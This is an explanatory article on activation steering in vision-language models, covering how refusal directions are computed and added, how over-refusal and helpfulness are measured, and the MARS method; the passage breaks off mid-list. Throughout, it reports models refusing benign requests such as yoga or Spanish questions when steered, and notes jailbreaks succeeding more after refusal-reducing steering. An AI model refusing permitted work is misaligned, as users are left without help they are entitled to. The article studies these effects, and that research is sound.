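# Effects of activation steering on helpfulness and over-refusal in multimodal models

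## What activation steering is and how it can cause over-refusal

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs by altering its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and answer. Steering leaves the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, unchanged.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Researchers steer such models mainly to make them refuse harmful requests. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) explain in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that unsafe images are harder to collect for safety training than unsafe text. As a result, these models mostly inherit their caution from the language model inside them, and visual input weakens it. Steering can restore some of that caution with little effort, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests or answer them worse.

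### From an image and a question to activations

Vision-language models usually have a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a very simple version called LLaVA. The encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and computes a feature vector for each. A matrix then converts each feature vector to the size of the vectors that the language model uses for text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with one vector per token. The converted patches also serve as tokens, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the question's tokens.

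The position of the image in the input sequence varies. Liu and colleagues randomly put the image before or after the question during training, and *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes inputs with the image in the middle of the instruction. Image tokens often make up most of the sequence. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for one image, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), while the model that *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes compresses 1,024 visual tokens to 256 before passing them to the language model. Some newer designs also add image information at a second point. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that takes extra features from three levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model.

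The language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, and each layer adds to that vector the information that an attention step gathers from the token and those before it, as well as the output of a small feed-forward network. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next word. The final token comes after both the image and the question, so attention can bring information from both into it. Most work on refusal reads activations at or very near this token.

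Steering adds one operation to this process. It shifts the activations of chosen tokens at a chosen layer, and the remaining layers compute from the shifted values. The same layers process visual and text tokens as vectors of the same size, so an experimenter can compute a steering vector from text prompts alone and add it while the model processes an image. Experiments are needed to determine whether the vector has the same effect in that setting.

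### The steering vector and the update

Activation steering was first developed for text-only models. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the activations at one layer while the model processed a new prompt. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. They found that steering worked best at the middle layers.

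A steering vector from one pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced the noise by averaging the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Refusal was one of the seven behaviours they steered. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) then studied refusal alone in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector at a single layer led the models to refuse harmless instructions.

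Researchers call this a difference-in-means vector. For refusal it is

v = (mean activation on refused inputs) − (mean activation on answered inputs)

Arditi and colleagues sorted their inputs by whether the instruction was harmful. D'Incà and colleagues also filtered by the model's response, keeping only the harmful prompts it refused and the harmless ones it answered. In both cases, the subtraction captures everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the refused prompts contain more alarming vocabulary, some of that difference ends up in v along with refusal.

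The basic steering update is

h′ = h + α · v/|v|

Here h is the activation before steering and h′ the activation after it. Dividing v by its length |v| leaves only its direction, which is the refusal direction when steering refusal. The multiplier α, called the steering strength, sets how far the activation moves. Its scale differs between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B at a strength of 100, Qwen-7B at 15 and Llama-3-8B at 2.5.

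One piece of algebra matters for everything that follows. The projection of an activation on the refusal direction, h · v/|v|, measures how far the activation already lies toward refusal. The update raises that projection by exactly α, whatever the request was. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names this as a major limitation of plain addition, which takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. A request on the verge of refusal and a request nowhere near it get the same push. (Later methods vary the push with the input, either by scaling it to the projection or by adding a gate, a component that decides for each input whether or how strongly to steer.)

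### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is refusing a benign request, meaning one that the model could answer without harm. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) use essentially this definition in *OR-Bench* and consider it the common one among developers. One of their examples is a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. That request is borderline-benign, meaning that its words (or, in a vision-language model, its image) resemble those of a harmful request.

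Steering a model toward refusal easily makes it refuse harmless requests, not only borderline ones. Arditi and colleagues report that Gemma 7B, with the refusal direction added, declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that Llama 3 refused 100% of harmless instructions when steered at the most effective layer. Milder interventions can also cause over-refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), raising a set of refusal-related features in Gemma-2-9B led it to refuse 8 of 50 benign questions, including one about learning Spanish. Random features of matched size led to no refusals in 150 trials, so the refusals depended on which features were raised, not just on the size of the change.

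Joad and colleagues asked whether a better choice of direction would help. They computed eleven refusal directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably in geometry but had nearly the same effect on behaviour. As steering strength grew, refusal of harmful and benign requests rose together with every direction. At the reported strength, Gemma-2-9B refused 92 to 100% of the harmful requests and 93 to 100% of the benign ones. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the unsteered model had already refused half of the benign requests and the reported strengths are near saturation, where nobody would want to deploy a model. The study also covered only three models, all text-only and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But these limitations don't easily explain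 why both refusal rates rose together, so choosing a better single direction seems unlikely to help much.

### Two other costs

Helpfulness is how fully a response gives the user what they asked for in a benign request. Over-refusal reduces helpfulness to zero for that request. Steering can also reduce helpfulness in two ways without causing a refusal.

Steering may make answers less accurate, less complete, or off the point. When Panickssery and colleagues added their refusal vector to Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability the model gave to the correct answer fell from 0.63 to 0.59 on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did not consider changes of that size significant, which seems fair at the modest steering strength they used.

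Steering at high strength can make a model's text repetitive or nonsensical. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because text quality dropped at larger ones, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model) also rose as steering covered more token positions.

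Separate scores can distinguish these effects. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scores relevance to the topic and coherence separately. Steered responses scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting methods, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88. These experiments steered personas and other traits, so the effects may differ in size when steering refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts a response as successful only if it shows the intended behaviour and is coherent. Without the coherence requirement, garbled text with no apology in it could be counted as an answer.

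A capability benchmark, which tests skill on ordinary tasks, cannot always distinguish over-refusal from a loss of ability, because its score falls both when a model refuses a question and when it answers incorrectly. D'Incà and colleagues found that raising the steering strength in vision-language models lowered accuracy on a benchmark of questions about images through over-refusal and, at higher strengths, through a general loss of ability. Benchmark scores can also miss damage from steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that the coherence of Qwen2.5-7B's writing collapsed, which the declines in its knowledge and fluency scores did not predict.

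### A worked example

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a model refuses whenever the projection of a request's activation on the refusal direction reaches 1.0. A harmful request has a projection of 0.6, so the unsteered model answers it. A borderline-benign request, such as the shop owner's question with a photograph of a shelf, has a projection of 0.4. A plain benign request, such as a question about the breed of a dog in a picture, has a projection of −0.5. Steering adds α to each projection.

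| Steering strength α | Harmful request | Borderline-benign request | Plain benign request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, model answers | 0.4, model answers | −0.5, model answers |
| 0.5 | 1.1, model refuses | 0.9, model answers | 0.0, model answers |
| 0.7 | 1.3, model refuses | 1.1, model refuses | 0.2, model answers |
| 1.6 | 2.2, model refuses | 2.0, model refuses | 1.1, model refuses |

The harmful request crosses the refusal threshold at a steering strength of 0.4, the shop owner's borderline request at 0.6, and the plain question about the dog at 1.5. A strength of 0.5 therefore works as intended, because the model refuses only the harmful request. At 0.7 it also refuses the shop owner's request, and at 1.6 it refuses all three. The useful range is narrow, from 0.4 up to 0.6.

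Suppose the designer checks for side effects using only plain benign questions. From 0.6 to 1.5, the check finds no over-refusal, although the model refuses the shop owner throughout that range. The 0% figure would be correct for the questions tested, but it would not measure over-refusal on the requests most at risk. Real tests have the same problem. Cui and colleagues note that random prompts from standard datasets yield very few refusals, because over-refusal typically arises on borderline prompts near the point where a model decides to refuse. That is why they deliberately wrote borderline prompts, and why *MOSSBench* (2024) exists as an over-refusal benchmark for requests with images.

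Adding the same amount to every projection doesn't change their order. If the borderline request in the example had been at 0.65, above the harmful one, no value of α could have made the model refuse the harmful request but answer the borderline one. Only a different direction or a push that depends on the input could help.

Real models are more complicated than a single axis with a sharp threshold. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that requests a text model wrongly refused lay among the answered ones in activation space, whereas the example implies they would lie near the harmful ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the same vector can strongly affect some inputs, have no effect on others and push a few in the wrong direction. D'Incà and colleagues also found that both safe and unsafe images can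 project strongly onto a refusal direction taken from text. Still, the broad pattern held in two of the three vision-language models whose steering strength they varied, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL 3.5 8B, where stronger steering led to more refusals of both unsafe and safe images.

To support a claim that steering preserved helpfulness, a study therefore needs to show what happened to benign requests and use tests that could have detected harm. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) shows how some tests can miss harm, though in its experiments text models were steered to refuse less, not more. The models largely kept their fluency and their scores on MMLU and GSM8K (a test of school mathematics), and they generally still refused ordinary harmful requests. But jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, succeeded more often on every model tested, a side effect that the other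 tests did not reveal.

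## How helpfulness, capability and over-refusal are measured

A model can refuse almost every borderline-benign request and still keep its score on a capability benchmark, so capability scores alone can miss over-refusal. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests. One variant, trained without the benign examples that normally limit refusal, refused 91.3% of the benign requests in an over-refusal benchmark. Its accuracy at pointing to things in images was still 65.1%, compared with 65.5% for the original model. This experiment changed the model's weights, not its activations, but steering could have the same effect.

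### Benchmarks of benign requests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 for text-only models. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One type of safe prompt uses words that can also have a violent meaning, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. Raters label each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. XSTest can show that steering made a vision-language model refuse safe prompts because of certain words, but it has no images, so it cannot test for refusals caused by pictures. The prompts are also short, public and several years old, so newer models may have been trained on them or close copies.

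*MOSSBench* has 300 benign requests with images, 100 for each of three scenarios. In "Exaggerated Risk", the image contains something alarming but irrelevant to the request, such as a gun shop on a street map. In "Negated Harm", the image shows something harmful in order to oppose it, such as a prohibition sign over a scene of domestic violence. In "Counterintuitive Interpretation", an innocent request has a far-fetched harmful reading. For example, a user shows a picture of a girl holding a parrot and asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

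The benchmark's scenarios were drafted with language models, and unnatural or harmful ones were removed by hand. Crowd workers then checked the rest. For 9% of the samples, most of the five workers thought an AI could not answer without providing harmful content. If those samples stayed in the benchmark, a model could defensibly refuse up to 27 of the 300 requests, so the ideal refusal rate may be somewhat above zero.

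A refusal count doesn't show why the model refused. To investigate this, the team took 30 requests that had triggered refusals and gave the models accurate, hand-written captions of the images. For Exaggerated Risk, the captions often stopped the refusals, because the models had misperceived the image, for example by mistaking a toy gun for a real one. In the other two scenarios, the models mostly kept refusing, even when the team also explained what the user wanted. Two steered models with the same over-refusal rate may therefore need different fixes.

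*MOSSBench* also has 244 harmful counterparts, made by adding explicit malice to the benign scenarios. Judging from the published percentages, 44 are for Negated Harm and 100 for each of the other two scenarios. The uneven split affects comparisons between papers, because the original results average the three scenario rates, whereas the figures from Shayegani and colleagues are consistent with a single rate over all 244 items. For the same GPT-4V responses, the first method gives a refusal rate of 41.9% on the harmful items and the second gives 48.4%.

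VLGuard, a safety dataset that Zong and colleagues published in 2024, has a benign split of 558 harmless images with harmless instructions. They designed this split to check whether models still help with ordinary requests after safety training. Its size makes small changes easier to detect, but most of its requests are plainly benign, closer to the earlier question about the dog than to the shop owner's.

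### Safe completion

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) tested models on images that contain a harmful instruction in plain type, such as a question about making a bomb, while the user asks only "Describe the image". Their preferred response is a safe completion, in which the model does the harmless part of the task and warns about the rest, instead of simply answering or refusing. For example, the model might describe the font and layout and say that the text contains a dangerous request, without repeating it.

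The benchmark pairs each of 1,200 harmful instructions, in 12 hazard categories, with a benign version made by replacing the harmful object (a bomb becomes a cake). Five altered versions of every image, such as a rotated one and one with a noisy background, bring the total to 14,400. An LLM judge labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, which offers an alternative instead of answering. A second judging step checks for safe completions.

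The refusal and safe-completion labels overlap, which makes the refusal rate easy to misread. The human baseline scores 100% on both, so the ideal response always counts as a refusal. Pixtral-12B had a refusal rate of 2.8% and a safe-completion rate of 2.7%, so nearly all of its refusals were the preferred response. GPT-4.1's rates were 70.4% and 0.2%, so almost none of its refusals were safe completions. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues estimate over-refusal by subtracting the safe-completion rate from the refusal rate, and this difference is the better measure. However, the second judge is instructed to check only whether the response describes the image, not whether it warns the user, so it could easily count an answer with a brief warning as a direct answer.

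The benign twins are a baseline rather than a test of over-refusal, because Ren and colleagues discarded any twin that seemed ambiguous or risky, using a model known for over-refusal as one of their filters. They mainly help separate reluctance from misunderstanding. Llama-4-Scout refused 12.7% of them, mostly because it misread the text or followed it as an instruction instead of describing the image. The benchmark has only one task and its images contain only text, so it can't show how a steered model would treat a photograph of a kitchen knife.

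### Capability benchmarks and what they miss

MM-Vet, which Yu and colleagues released in 2023, has 218 open-ended questions about 200 images. Many combine skills, such as reading prices from a photograph and adding them up. GPT-4 compares each response with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1. The open-ended format is closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice test, but the reference answers are mostly short, so scores depend more on whether the response contains the right fact than on whether it would be useful. Scores can also shift when researchers use a different version of the grading model.

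MMBench, also from 2023, has roughly 3,000 multiple-choice questions covering 20 skills. The model answers each question several times with the options in a different order and gets credit only if it is right every time, which makes it much harder to earn credit by guessing.

MMMU, from the same year, has about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with images such as charts, diagrams and chemical structures. Most are multiple-choice, and studies usually report results on a validation set of 900. When the standard scoring program finds no valid option in a response to a multiple-choice question, it picks one at random, so a refusal on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average. If a model scored 60% on four-option questions and steering made it refuse one in ten, regardless of difficulty, its score would fall to about 56.5%, compared with 54% if refusals were marked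 wrong.

Multiple-choice accuracy can stay flat while open-ended help gets worse, for several general reasons. To choose the right letter, the model only has to give it a higher probability than the other letters. Steering can change those probabilities considerably without changing which one is highest. Open-ended answers also give errors more chances to occur. If every generated token had an independent 1% chance of derailing the answer, a one-letter answer would go wrong 1% of the time and a 200-token answer 87% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect of length. Multiple-choice scores also don't measure much of what a user cares about. A model that stops explaining its reasoning and starts adding warnings gets the same score if it still picks the same letters.

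Conversely, a loss of ability can look like safety or extreme caution unless accuracy is scored separately. In another variant, Shayegani and colleagues removed all the training data that taught the model to give coordinates. Pointing accuracy fell to 6.7%, while the refusal rate on one set of harmful pointing requests rose to 100% because the judge counts empty outputs as refusals. The model also "refused" every benign pointing request in two test sets.

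### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search responses for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Phrase matching is fast and gives the same result every time, but it makes predictable mistakes. It would count "I cannot see any cracks, so the shelf should hold" as a refusal, even though the response answers the question. It might also count a response as compliance when it is gibberish, or when it lectures a shop owner on the ethics of shoplifting without answering their question, because neither needs to contain any of the phrases.

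These mistakes would matter less in a before-and-after comparison if their rate stayed constant, but steering can change that rate by changing the model's wording. A refusal vector could make the model apologize before an otherwise complete answer, and phrase matching would then overstate over-refusal.

An LLM judge can apply a definition of refusal instead of a list of phrases, but the result depends on the definition. For human raters, *MOSSBench* counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if the answer is wrong or irrelevant. An answer with a safety warning also counts as compliance, but a response that first refuses and then answers counts as a refusal. The GPT-4V judge received similar instructions plus a phrase-matching rule, under which responses containing phrases like "unfortunately" or "As an AI" were to be marked as refusals.

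The benchmark's results include both human and GPT-4V labels. For all nine open-source models, GPT-4V's labels gave a higher refusal rate than the human labels, by about 2 to 9 percentage points. The largest difference was for mPLUG-Owl2, at 10% against 0.67%. The extra phrase rule may explain some of this, but for Claude 3 Sonnet GPT-4V's labels gave a lower rate, 55% against 65%. These models and the judge are old, and current judges may well be better, but a fixed correction can't remove an error that changes sign from one model to another. The error may also differ between the steered and unsteered versions of a model.

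Human labels are the best check, though they depend on the definition as well. The *MOSSBench* team agreed on 97.8% of a random 300 responses, which shows that the rules are clear. It doesn't show that the rules capture helpfulness, since careful raters would all label a wrong answer with three warnings as compliance. A reasonable compromise is to use an LLM judge for the full test and have people label a sample from both the steered and the unsteered model, without knowing which is which. The study can then report the judge's error rate for each. (A model may also decline because the image doesn't contain the answer, which calls for a separate label.)

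### Reading benign and harmful refusals together

A rise in refusals of benign requests can mean that a model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only that it has become more cautious about everything. A rise in refusals of harmful requests is equally ambiguous, because it can come from better discrimination or from more caution overall. Researchers need both rates to distinguish a change in discrimination from a change in caution.

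Shayegani and colleagues, for example, tested two models with different system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. They ran the benign *MOSSBench* requests and their harmful counterparts with no system prompt, with a generic safety prompt, and with a version of that prompt that also let the model refuse by returning dummy coordinates. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

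| Model | System prompt | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Gap (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 15.3% | 73.8% | 58.5 | 1.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | generic safety | 27.7% | 85.2% | 57.5 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | safety with dummy coordinates | 40.3% | 89.8% | 49.5 | 1.52 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | none | 2.3% | 48.0% | 45.7 | 1.95 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | generic safety | 5.3% | 61.9% | 56.6 | 1.92 |
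| VisionReasoner-7B | safety with dummy coordinates | 5.7% | 62.3% | 56.6 | 1.89 |

The safety prompts look successful if only harmful requests are counted, but they look like a failure on benign requests, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that the prompts made the models more cautious overall, not better calibrated. The results for VisionReasoner-7B seem to contradict this, because the gap between its rates on harmful and benign requests grew by 11 points.

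The gap is a poor measure here, because rates near zero have little room to move. Signal detection theory, which studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, offers a better one:

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on benign requests)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ rises when a model gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but stays the same when the model only becomes more cautious. This assumes that both kinds of request follow normal curves of equal width along the model's scale of caution, which is at best roughly true.

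The prompts didn't raise d′ for either model. It fell slightly, by amounts that could easily be chance with this many items, so the conclusion about caution seems right for both. Adding the same amount to every projection would also leave d′ unchanged in the simple threshold model of the previous section. A steering method described as selective should therefore raise d′, or at least make the model refuse fewer benign requests than a safety prompt does at the same refusal rate for harmful ones. Tests of steering meant to reduce refusals should check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

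### Margins of error

Most over-refusal benchmarks are small enough for chance to matter. If a model refuses a share p of n requests, the 95% margin of error is about

± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table below shows the margins for a 15% refusal rate at several sample sizes. The last column is for a model that refuses nothing.

| Number of requests | Margin of error at a 15% refusal rate | Upper limit after zero refusals |
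|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points | 3.0% |
| 250 | ±4.4 points | 1.2% |
| 300 | ±4.0 points | 1.0% |
| 558 | ±3.0 points | 0.5% |

The first row corresponds to a single *MOSSBench* scenario, and the others to XSTest, the full set of benign *MOSSBench* requests and VLGuard's benign split. Given the margin in the first row, differences of a few points between scenarios mean very little. The same formula gives a margin of about 3 points for a typical score on MMMU's 900 validation questions. All these margins are calculated as if the requests were a random sample from a larger population, but people wrote and selected them, so the uncertainty about real users' requests is larger.

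#### Comparing the same requests before and after steering

Suppose a model refuses 30 of 300 benign requests before steering and 42 after, a rise of 4 points. If these were two separate samples, the margin of error on the change would be ±5.2 points and the rise could be chance. But the same requests appear in both runs, so a paired comparison can do better. Let b be the number of requests that only the steered model refuses, and c the number that only the unsteered model refuses. The change is (b − c)/n, with a margin of error of about

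± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the steered model refused 14 new requests and answered 2 that it used to refuse, the margin is ±2.6 points and the rise is clear. If it refused 40 new requests and answered 28 old ones, the refusal rates are the same as in the first case, but the margin is ±5.4 points. Steering also changed the outcome for 68 requests in the second case, which the rates don't show. McNemar's test similarly checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain if each of the b + c changes were a fair coin flip. Studies rarely need new experiments to report b and c, because they already have the labels. However, they should use deterministic decoding or repeat the runs, since random variation in the model's output also switches requests between refused and answered.

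#### When a study observes no refusals

When the observed refusal rate is zero, the margin-of-error formula gives ±0, which understates the uncertainty. The rule of three gives a more useful upper limit. If the true refusal rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so a study that finds no refusals in 50 requests can rule out only refusal rates above about 6%.

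Shayegani and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of 300 benign questions adapted from a dataset about direct harm, so the upper limit on its refusal rate is about 1%. This limit applies only to requests like those tested, and the same model refused 15.3% of the benign *MOSSBench* requests.

### A sound test of a steering method

Researchers have to choose the steering strength before the final test, which requires three separate sets of requests: one for computing the steering vector, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the results. If they try ten strengths on the test set and report the best, part of the measured improvement will be luck. With 300 requests and a true refusal rate of 15% at every strength, the lowest of ten independent measurements would average about 3 percentage points below the true rate. The real bias is smaller because runs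 on the same requests are not independent, but it always makes the method look better.

Even after choosing a steering strength, a study should report results over a range of strengths, including zero. These results show whether performance holds up over a wide range around the chosen strength or drops sharply just above it. They also allow methods to be compared fairly, at strengths where they refuse the same share of harmful requests. A method that refuses 5% of benign requests isn't better than one that refuses 10% if it also refuses far fewer harmful requests.

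Tests of over-refusal need to include borderline benign requests with images, along with their harmful counterparts. The benign requests also need to differ from the data used to build or tune the method. Shayegani and colleagues trained one variant with safety examples that all asked for a location in the image. It refused 2 to 4% of benign location requests similar to those in its training, but 55.0% of the benign *MOSSBench* requests, which call for an answer in words. The type of answer requested can also affect the refusal rate on the same set of requests. Under the safety prompt with dummy coordinates, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 43.7% of one set of benign requests when they asked for a text answer and 2.3% when they asked for a location.

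Open-ended tasks come next. Judges should compare steered and unsteered answers to the same requests without knowing which is which, and score relevance, completeness and coherence. Refusals need care here. If a steered model refuses the hardest requests, the average quality of its remaining answers can go up, although users get less help. One solution is to report both the quality of the answers and the overall helpfulness, with each refusal counted as zero:

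overall helpfulness = (1 − refusal rate) × average quality of the answers

If refusals score zero, a model that answers every request with an average quality of 0.80 has an overall helpfulness of 0.80. If steering raises the refusal rate to 10% and the average quality of the remaining answers to 0.82, overall helpfulness falls to about 0.74.

The last step is to repeat the experiment with several random vectors, since random vectors differ, using the same length, layer and token positions as for the refusal vector. If the random vectors lower capability as much as the refusal vector does, the loss comes from disturbing the model in general. If only the refusal vector causes over-refusal, its direction is responsible. This control can change how a result is interpreted. For example, *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found that removing a standard difference-in-means direction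 from a safety-tuned vision-language model affected its safety score about as much as removing random directions did.

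## Refusal directions taken from text and applied to images: MARS

D'Incà and colleagues wanted to make vision-language models refuse unsafe images without having to collect any. They took refusal directions from text prompts alone and used them to steer the models as they processed images. The models refused more unsafe images, but in some settings they also refused nearly every safe one. D'Incà and colleagues built Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS) to fix this.

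### Steering captions with a direction from text

To compute the directions, they ran each model on 100 harmful prompts from the MaliciousInstruct dataset and 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. At every layer, they took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets at the last input token. They then asked the models to caption images from ViSU, which has about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images in 20 categories, and counted refusals by phrase matching.

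The first experiments used this update, where d is the refusal direction scaled to length 1:

h′ = h + α (h · d) d

Unlike plain addition, this rule makes the push proportional to the activation's existing projection, so a strength of 1 doubles the projection. An activation with a positive projection moves further toward refusal, and one with a negative projection moves further toward answering. The rule therefore works well only if unsafe images tend to have positive projections and safe images negative ones.

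D'Incà and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL 3.5 8B at one layer at a time, with a strength of 1. At the vast majority of layers, the models refused more unsafe images than safe ones. Refusal of unsafe images peaked at layer 31 in Gemma 3, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 19 in InternVL 3.5, but steering at those layers could also make the models refuse safe images. Over-refusal was worst at layer 10 of Gemma 3, where the model refused 96.4% of the safe images. Choosing a layer only by how many unsafe images the model refuses would miss this problem.

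For each model, they then steered at the layer with the widest gap between the two refusal rates, raising the strength as far as 3.0. Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refused more safe and unsafe images, and capability fell at high strengths on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with up to ten options per question. Gemma 3 refused fewer safe images than the other two, but its safety was already getting worse at a strength of 2.0. One plausible reason is that its text was starting to break down, since phrase matching counts gibberish as an answer rather than a refusal.

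### Why safe images look like refusals

D'Incà and colleagues found that Gemma 3's activations for images lie in a different place from those for text. They plotted safe and unsafe images alongside the text prompts they had used to compute the refusal direction. The refused and answered prompts formed two clusters, but the safe and unsafe images both projected strongly toward refusal.

A simple way to think about this is to split an image's projection into two parts:

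h · d = m + s

The term m comes from the presence of an image, and s comes from what the image shows. If m is large and positive, the total is positive for a photograph of a picnic as well as one of a stabbing, and the steering rule pushes both toward refusal.

However, a large projection doesn't by itself make a model refuse. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the safe images, even though they projected strongly onto the refusal direction. The direction separates refused text from answered text, and a shift along it may not affect later layers in the same way when an image causes it. The image component seems to distort the steering rule's output much more than the model's own refusal behavior.

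To measure the problem, D'Incà and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their separation score is

Sep = (mean cosine with d over unsafe images) − (mean cosine with d over safe images)

The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea of a shared image component. It compared activations for the same prompts with and without an image, in five models at three layers each. Benign and harmful images shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between the two average shifts in all 15 cases. The image shift also overlapped with a refusal direction taken from text, with a mean cosine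 of 0.35, which is 15 to 25 times the overlap expected from random vectors. The image shifts of the two models that could be compared directly were almost at right angles, so a correction computed for one model probably won't work in another.

Yin and colleagues also tested how the image shift affects behavior. Subtracting it at one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusals of jailbreak images from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting random vectors of the same length left the rate at 15.9%. The shift was therefore suppressing refusal in that model, whereas images in Gemma 3 sit toward the refusal side. The models differ, but this contrast is another reason not to equate projection with behavior.

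*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) reports a further problem in three models that accept text, images and audio. As non-text inputs moved further from their text equivalents, the harmful inputs that the model refused and those it answered overlapped more along the refusal direction. In the one model plotted, image-only inputs moved furthest. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) similarly reports that refusal signals collapse in the middle layers for harmful inputs that combine modalities. Subtracting m would solve the problem if images only added that constant, but if they also shrink the differences in s, some unsafe images will look safe even after a perfect correction for m.

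### The steps of MARS

MARS starts by estimating the image component. D'Incà and colleagues ran each model on 128 randomly colored images, which have the visual structure of an image but no meaningful content, and averaged the activations to get a neutral mean μ. They subtract it from the activation of each new input:

h_c = h − μ

(ASTRA, the subject of the next section, has a centering step as well.)

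Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neutral mean has a projection of 3.0, a safe photograph 2.6 and an unsafe one 3.5. The first steering rule would push both photographs strongly toward refusal. Centering changes their projections to −0.4 and 0.5, so the sign now distinguishes them. It moves the zero point but adds no information about harm, because subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the difference between the two projections at 0.9.

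This also affects how to read the separation score, which rose across layers and models after centering. Part of that rise is arithmetic. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the activation, and removing a large component shared by all the images shortens the activations, so the same difference in projection gives a larger difference in cosine. The refusal rates are therefore better evidence.

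Next comes a gate, which lets through only positive projections:

s = max(0, h_c · d) d

In this formula and those below, s is a vector, not the scalar used earlier. If the centered projection is zero or negative, s is zero and MARS leaves the activation alone. Otherwise, MARS sets the steering strength from the distance between the centered activation and the nearer of two points, the average answered text prompt μ_acc and the average refused one μ_ref:

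r = min(|h_c − μ_acc|, |h_c − μ_ref|)

α = r / (|s| + ε)

h′ = h + α s

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius r around the activation a trust region. They argue that a step inside it keeps the activation within the region the text data cover, whereas a longer step might result in an activation unlike any the model has produced.

Substituting the formulas into each other gives a surprising result. The length of s cancels, so the whole update is approximately

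h′ = h + r d if h_c · d > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

The push therefore doesn't depend on how far past zero the input is. A safe photograph with a centered projection of 0.01 gets the same push as an unsafe one with a projection of 0.5, if both are equally far from the nearer text average. The "adaptive" strength adapts to the distance from text rather than to apparent harm. That distance, r, also includes every dimension of the activation, most of which probably have little to do with refusal. The zero point matters a lot, because a safe image just on the wrong side of it gets the full push. The trust-region argument is also not conclusive, since a step of length r along d usually ends somewhere other than the text average that set its length.

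MARS applies the update to all input positions and to the first generated token, at a single layer. To choose that layer, it adds up three scores, each rescaled to the same range across layers:

- Direction consistency is the cosine between the refusal direction and a second one computed from different harmful and harmless prompts.
- Separability is the accuracy of sorting new text prompts into safe and unsafe by the nearer average.
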